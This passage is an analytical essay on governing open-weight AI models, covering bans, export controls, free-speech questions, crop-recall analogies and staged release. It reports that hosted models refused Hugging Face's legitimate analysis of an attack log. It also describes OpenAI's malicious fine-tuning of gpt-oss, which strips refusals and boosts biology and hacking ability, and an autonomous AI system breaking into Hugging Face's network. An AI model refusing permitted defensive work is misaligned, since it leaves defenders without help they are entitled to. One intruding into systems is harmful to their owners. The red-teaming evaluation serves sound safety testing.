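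A law like this applies to a file on a private computer, regardless of who trained the model or what its licence says. It also covers a small adapter that contains none of the original weights, which copyright probably would not cover. But police still have to find the file, and prosecutors must show that someone made or adapted the model for the prohibited purpose, so a general image generator is outside the offence even if people can misuse it.

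A ban works best when a model has one obvious purpose. Few people would defend a model built to produce abuse images, whereas a language model with its refusals removed might write violent fiction for one user and fraudulent emails for another. For such a model, a law against fraud is easier to justify than a ban on the model itself.

### Export controls on something already public

Export controls restrict who can receive a technology, but they are poorly suited to open-weight models because publication makes the models available everywhere at once. In January 2025 the US issued an export rule covering the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The rule excluded open-weight models, according to King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips*. *The Open Weight Paradox* explains that US export law generally does not control technology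 once it is publicly available without limits on further sharing. The Trump administration later decided not to enforce the January 2025 rule, according to Mayer Brown (2026).

The government then tried a different approach with closed models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). Both models became available again on 1 July.

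Whether the law allows this is disputed. Mayer Brown reports that the department treated remote access to a model as a "release" of technology. But a user of a hosted model receives only answers, not the weights, and an essay in the Harvard Law Review suggests that such access does not count as a release under recent regulations.

In practice, though, the directive worked at once, because Anthropic had the only authorised copies and could switch them off. If Anthropic had published the weights in May, the same letter could have stopped further uploads by the company but would not have affected copies people already had.

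The day after the directive, the Chinese company Z.AI released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence. Lawfare calls this the market's reply. Building a model takes far longer than a day, so Z.AI cannot have built it because of the directive, but the release gave foreign customers an alternative that Washington could not switch off.

Khawam argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. The clearest is before first publication, when one company holds the weights. Another is the supply of advanced chips that very large models need. Neither helps with a published model that runs on a laptop. Schiffer (2026), in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, is more pessimistic and thinks export controls can no longer determine which country leads in AI.

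### Proposals on Chinese models

To control open-weight models from abroad, the US would have to restrict what comes in. In 2026, some officials suggested restricting Chinese models in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia and a trade group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against this. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues that the campaign succeeded too well, because the government then left open-weight models out of its risk reviews. MacCarthy (2026), in *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, also prefers mandatory safety testing to a ban, and would apply it to models from any country.

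Meyers (2026), in *Where the Weight Lies*, asks what a ban on open-weight models would look like and whether anyone could enforce it. Much of the difficulty comes from derivatives. Two days after the Anthropic directive, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen. A ban on Chinese models would have to specify whether that model counts as Chinese and how to treat the more than 170,000 other Qwen derivatives. If derivatives were exempt, a company could fine-tune a banned model slightly and keep using it. If derivatives were covered, enforcers would have to prove that a model was derived from a banned one, and a distilled copy might still escape the ban.

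Like licence terms, a ban would work best on large companies. It could keep Chinese models out of banks and government offices while doing little to stop criminals from using them at home.

### Whether publishing weights is speech

A US law requiring permission to publish weights would also face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. The closest precedent is the case of Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it in the 1990s. Export rules required a licence, which the State Department refused. As an essay in Lawfare recounts, a federal district court held that both the paper and the source code were speech, and that the licence requirement was an unconstitutional prior restraint, meaning a rule that blocks speech before publication.

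Publishing source code communicates ideas between people, because programmers write it and other programmers read it. But nobody writes weights directly, and hardly anyone can learn anything by reading them, so a court might see publishing them as closer to handing over a machine than to communicating ideas. The higher courts also never settled the encryption question. An appeals panel sided with Bernstein in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing.

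Another essay in Lawfare argues that large language models have a clear claim to be pure speech because of how developers make them and what they contain. A restriction would then have to pass strict scrutiny, so the government would need a compelling reason and a narrowly drawn rule. Preventing a biological attack is a compelling reason, but a licence requirement for every large model might not be narrow enough.

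Weights lack a human author, which counts against copyright in them but may matter less for free speech. The Constitution protects a newspaper's decision to print a table of numbers even if nobody composed it. A releaser could therefore have a right to publish weights but no right to control what others do with them.

US courts have not had to decide this. The president's 2026 executive order expressly rejected mandatory licensing for the publication or release of AI models, according to Reason's *The White House vs. Anthropic's New AI Model* (2026). *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) recommends that Congress include free-speech protections in any licensing requirement, even though it is unclear whether weights are speech. In film censorship cases, the Supreme Court required a quick decision from the licensing body and prompt review by a judge. Such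 deadlines would be harder to meet for a model whose dangers take months to test, and a mistaken approval could not be reversed once the weights were public.

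## Deciding what to release when nothing can be recalled

Most measures against the misuse of a published model depend on hosts, modifiers or governments, but the releaser alone decides whether to publish it and cannot reverse that decision. By contrast, two companies removed an engineered crop from the food supply after it had spread, though this took years and cost a great deal.

### Two seed recalls

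StarLink maize, which US regulators had approved only for animal feed, never covered more than 0.43% of US maize land, according to EPA's *White Paper Concerning Dietary Exposure to Cry9C Protein Produced by StarLink® Corn* (2008). But its pollen reached neighbouring fields, and grain elevators mixed harvests from many farms. Aventis stopped selling the seed in September 2000, yet about 9.5% of grain tests were still positive the following spring and summer. The test could detect one StarLink kernel in 800, so a small amount could make a large load test positive.

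More than 400 mills and other grain businesses then ran over 4 million tests. In the year to September 2006, about 0.01% of tests were positive, or roughly seven a month. A more sensitive laboratory test still found traces in about 11% of samples from 2005, but in amounts far below one kernel in 800. The Food and Drug Administration withdrew its advice to test in April 2008 (EPA, 2008).

GAO's *Genetically Engineered Crops* (2008), a report by the US Congress's audit office, cites one study that estimated maize growers' lost revenue in the first year at $26 million to $288 million, and the federal government's indirect costs at $172 million to $776 million. The true cost is hard to determine because good weather and weaker demand may also have lowered maize prices.

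Bayer's LibertyLink rice spread without ever going on sale. In July 2006 the company told the U.S. Department of Agriculture (USDA) that it had found an experimental herbicide-tolerant rice, LLRICE601, in an ordinary variety called Cheniere. A research station in Louisiana had grown both between 1999 and 2001, but investigators could not establish how the two had mixed. USDA tested 396 samples from 57 rice varieties and found LLRICE601 only in Cheniere, according to the seed-industry news site SeedQuest. A second experimental rice turned up in one other variety.

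Exports had already carried the rice abroad. Greenpeace (2018), which campaigns against engineered crops, lists 30 countries with confirmed contamination by July 2007. The list includes Canada, although Canada's food inspection agency, CFIA (2007), did not detect LLRICE601 at its reporting level in samples of US long-grain rice. Japan banned US long-grain rice, and testing rules effectively ended the trade with the European Union. USDA approved LLRICE601 in November 2006, which made the traces legal in the United States but did not bring these buyers back.

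By the end of 2007, the US rice industry had tested samples representing 1.62 million tonnes of the new crop and found no LibertyLink traits in 99.5% of it, according to SeedQuest's *U.S. rice industry seed plan clears genetically engineered rice from commercial supply* (2007). Endres and Johnson's *$750 Million Settlement in GM Rice Contamination* (2011) reports that Bayer later agreed to pay farmers $750 million.

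Both clean-ups were easier because people and animals ate the contaminated grain, and mixing diluted what remained. Running a model does not use it up, and each copy works just as well when few others exist. If a million people downloaded a model and 99.99% of the copies disappeared, 100 would remain, and any one of them would be enough to spread the model again.

### Testing the worst derivative

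A developer that tests only the model it plans to release will miss what other people can turn it into. So before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to make a dangerous version itself. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which it calls malicious fine-tuning.

They imagined an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They used the larger of the two gpt-oss models and trained it in two ways:

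- They rewarded it for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and its general abilities survived.
- They trained separate versions to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. The biology version practised on specialist questions with a web browser. The hacking version practised on 264 contest problems in which a player breaks into a test system to find a hidden code.

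Wallace and colleagues compared the results with those of three open-weight models, from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, and of o3, a closed OpenAI model. OpenAI had judged o3 below its "High" danger level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help towards making a known biological threat.

On OpenAI's own biology tests, the fine-tuned model beat o3 on one test, by one point, and did worse on the rest. On tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and scored 3 to 5 points higher than the DeepSeek model with a browser. Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. The version fine-tuned for hacking barely improved. It solved none of the simulated network attacks without hints, and Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional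 contest problems.

OpenAI published the model after its internal safety advisers concluded that even the fine-tuned versions did not reach the High level (*gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card*, 2025).

This is a much better test than counting how often the original model refuses, but it probably understates the worst case. The training sets were small, the tools around the model were simple, and nobody tried restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. People can also build better tools for the same weights years later. On the other hand, the test may have overstated the risk that gpt-oss added to what was already available, because Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models.

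OpenAI also had an interest in the result, since it wanted to release the model. Few releasers can spend millions of dollars imitating an attacker, but even a small one can afford to remove the model's refusals and test it again, and it should expect the public to do at least that much.

### Comparing it with what people can already get

The study also examined whether gpt-oss would give people something they could not get elsewhere. On most biology tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near its level. Withholding a new model prevents little harm if an equally capable one is already public.

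In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how quickly open-weight models catch up with closed ones at hacking. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that they trailed by 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI's earlier *Frontier AI Trends Report* estimated the general gap at 4 to 8 months.

The lower figure, 4 months, comes from 70 short tasks with five attempts at each. On these tasks, Z.AI's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. The upper figure comes from longer simulated attacks, including one on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On that attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, released less than seven months earlier. AISI gives more weight to the short tasks because it had fewer of the long ones.

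DeepSeek's V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but refusals hardly affected the tests because the testers could ask again. The simulated networks had no defenders, however, so the results do not show how the models would do against a well-protected company. AISI also warns that open models may not match the next advance as quickly, because two closed models made unusually large jumps in April 2026.

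A releaser should compare models' prices as well as their abilities. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro cost $0.28. A new model with no new abilities could still let criminals attack many more targets if it did the same work at a fortieth of the price.

Comparing only with existing models has another problem. Suppose every developer considers it safe to publish a model 5% more capable than the best one available. After ten releases, the level has risen by 63%:

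1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

No single release looks like a large step, so Wallace and colleagues recommend that developers also consider the absolute level of danger. A developer could set a level of danger above which it will not publish a model's weights, whatever its competitors have done.

### Choosing how much to release

A releaser has more choices than publishing everything or nothing.

| Choice | What the releaser can still change | Main weakness |
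|---|---|---|
| Full release | Only later versions | Any mistake is permanent |
| Delayed release | Everything until the release date | Helps only if someone uses the time |
| Vetted users, on the releaser's servers | Who has access, the filters and the model | Users must send their data to the releaser and rely on it to keep the service running |
| Vetted users, with the weights | Very little after a leak | Every recipient is another possible source of a leak |
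| Smaller or filtered model | The stronger version, which stays private | Less useful, and a small model runs on more private computers |
| No release | Everything | The public gets no benefit, and someone else may publish an equal model |

Giving weights to vetted users is riskier than it sounds, as Meta discovered with its first Llama model. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the file, and the chances are independent, the probability of at least one leak among n recipients is

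1 − 0.99ⁿ

That is about 18% for 20 recipients and more than 99% for 500. Access through the releaser's own servers avoids this problem, and the releaser can end that access at any time.

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019. It published the smallest of four versions in February and the largest in November, and watched for misuse in between. But someone else can easily end such a delay. In August, two graduate students published their own version of the largest model, using about $50,000 worth of computing. GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless, so its release is weak evidence of how well staging would work for a dangerous model.

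When the evidence is unclear, a releaser has good reason to start with one of the more limited options, because it can publish the weights later but cannot recall them once they are published. Waiting still has a downside, mostly for people who would have used the model well.

### Preparing for what follows

By monitoring derivatives, the releaser can learn whether its tests missed something before it publishes its next model, even though it cannot recall the current one. It could test the most downloaded derivatives first and repeat the worst-case test when better fine-tuning methods appear.

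Hosts need information before the release rather than after the first incident. The releaser can give them a lineage test, the hashes of files it considers dangerous, and the name of someone to call. It should also decide beforehand what finding would make it issue a warning, because a company that has just launched a popular model has a strong incentive to treat bad news as inconclusive.

The most useful preparation may be to strengthen whatever the model could attack. If a model is good at finding software flaws, this means letting defenders use it first to find and fix flaws in widely used programs. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as preparation time for defenders.

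### What a six-month delay buys

Suppose a developer has a model that can find 10,000 serious flaws in widely used software, and is choosing between publishing it today and in six months. During a delay, selected defenders can use the model on the developer's servers. They fix 10% of the remaining flaws each month, both before and after publication. Attackers have nothing as good until someone publishes this model or an equal one.

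If the delay lasts D months and an equal public model appears after T months, the number of flaws left when attackers get the ability is

10,000 × 0.9^min(D, T)

The table's last column roughly measures attackers' opportunities by adding up the flaws still open at the start of each month from then on.

| What happens | Attackers get the ability | Flaws left | Total opportunities |
|---|---|---|---|
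| Immediate release | Now | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Delay, and defenders use it | After 6 months | 5,314 | 53,144 |
| Delay, but defenders start only at release | After 6 months | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Delay, but an equal model appears after 2 months | After 2 months | 8,100 | 81,000 |
| Delay, but an equal model is already public | Now | 10,000 | 100,000 |

The six-month delay nearly halves attackers' opportunities if defenders use all of it to prepare. If they do nothing until the release, the same attacks happen later. If an equally capable model becomes available after two months, the last four months of the delay protect nobody and only keep the model from people who would have used it well.

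AISI's estimate suggests that an open model might match a closed frontier model after 4 to 7 months. If one did so after 4 months, 6,561 flaws would remain, but if it took 7 months, the developer would get the full benefit of its delay.

Real defenders would do worse than this in some ways. Programmers keep adding new flaws, and many organisations are slow to install fixes. Biology is probably a harder case, because developing a vaccine or improving hospital ventilation takes much longer than correcting a program. A six-month delay might then achieve little, and the developer would have to choose between a much longer delay and not publishing that version at all.

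### The case for review before release

People who want an outside review before release argue mainly that a release is permanent. AISI calls the misuse risk from publishing a dangerous model "persistent and irreversible". The developer also gets the credit and the customers, while strangers bear most of the harm. Bayer could at least pay farmers for lost sales, but a start-up that gives its model away may have no money to compensate anyone.

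Experience with crops supports deciding whether a product is safe before releasing it, rather than relying on conditions of use afterwards. After StarLink corn, which was approved only for animal feed, turned up in food, the EPA stopped approving insect-resistant crops for feed alone because it could no longer assume that growers and grain buyers would keep them out of food. Publishing a capable model under a licence that forbids weapons work similarly assumes that whoever downloads it will obey the licence.

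Crops also show how a review can fail. LibertyLink rice was under regulation when it escaped. GAO found that USDA could not inspect every field trial and that the companies had detected most violations themselves. A reviewer of AI models would probably also depend on developers to find problems, unless it had its own computing power and staff who could fine-tune a model as well as an attacker could.

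### The case against restricting release

Restricting a model may send its users elsewhere. In July 2026 David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, argued that limiting American models on tasks that Chinese models already perform only makes the United States less competitive (SiliconANGLE, 2026). He also accused the leading developers of closed models of wanting the government to eliminate their open-source competitors.

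The first argument is strong when an equal model is available, and AISI's figures show that one often is within months. It is much weaker for a model well ahead of everything public, where even a few months can matter. Closed developers can profit from a rule that is also justified, so accusing them of self-interest does not settle whether the danger is real.

The worry about power applies whatever companies' motives are. If only a few hold the best models, they decide who may use them and for what. They can also change or withdraw a model that other businesses rely on, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026. Someone who has downloaded the weights can keep using the same model for years. Outside researchers also need weights for some kinds of safety research.

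Defenders may lose the most when developers withhold weights. In July 2026 an autonomous AI system broke into part of Hugging Face's internal network. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the company first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions with hosted commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. The company then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours a job that would usually take days. Running the model locally also meant it did not have to send the stolen passwords and keys in the log to an outside provider.

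Fortune (2026) reports that the models that refused were Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The intruder was a combination of OpenAI's models, including one not yet released. Keeping weights private therefore did not prevent this attack, and open weights helped the victim understand it.

Hugging Face advised having a capable model ready to run in-house before an emergency. It did not use the incident to attack safeguards on hosted models, although its business depends on open ones. Anthropic could solve part of the problem by vetting security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them, but those teams would still have to send Anthropic their logs. The incident is a good argument for having some open model as capable as GLM-5.2, but a weaker one for releasing a far more capable model, because the next intruder could download it too.
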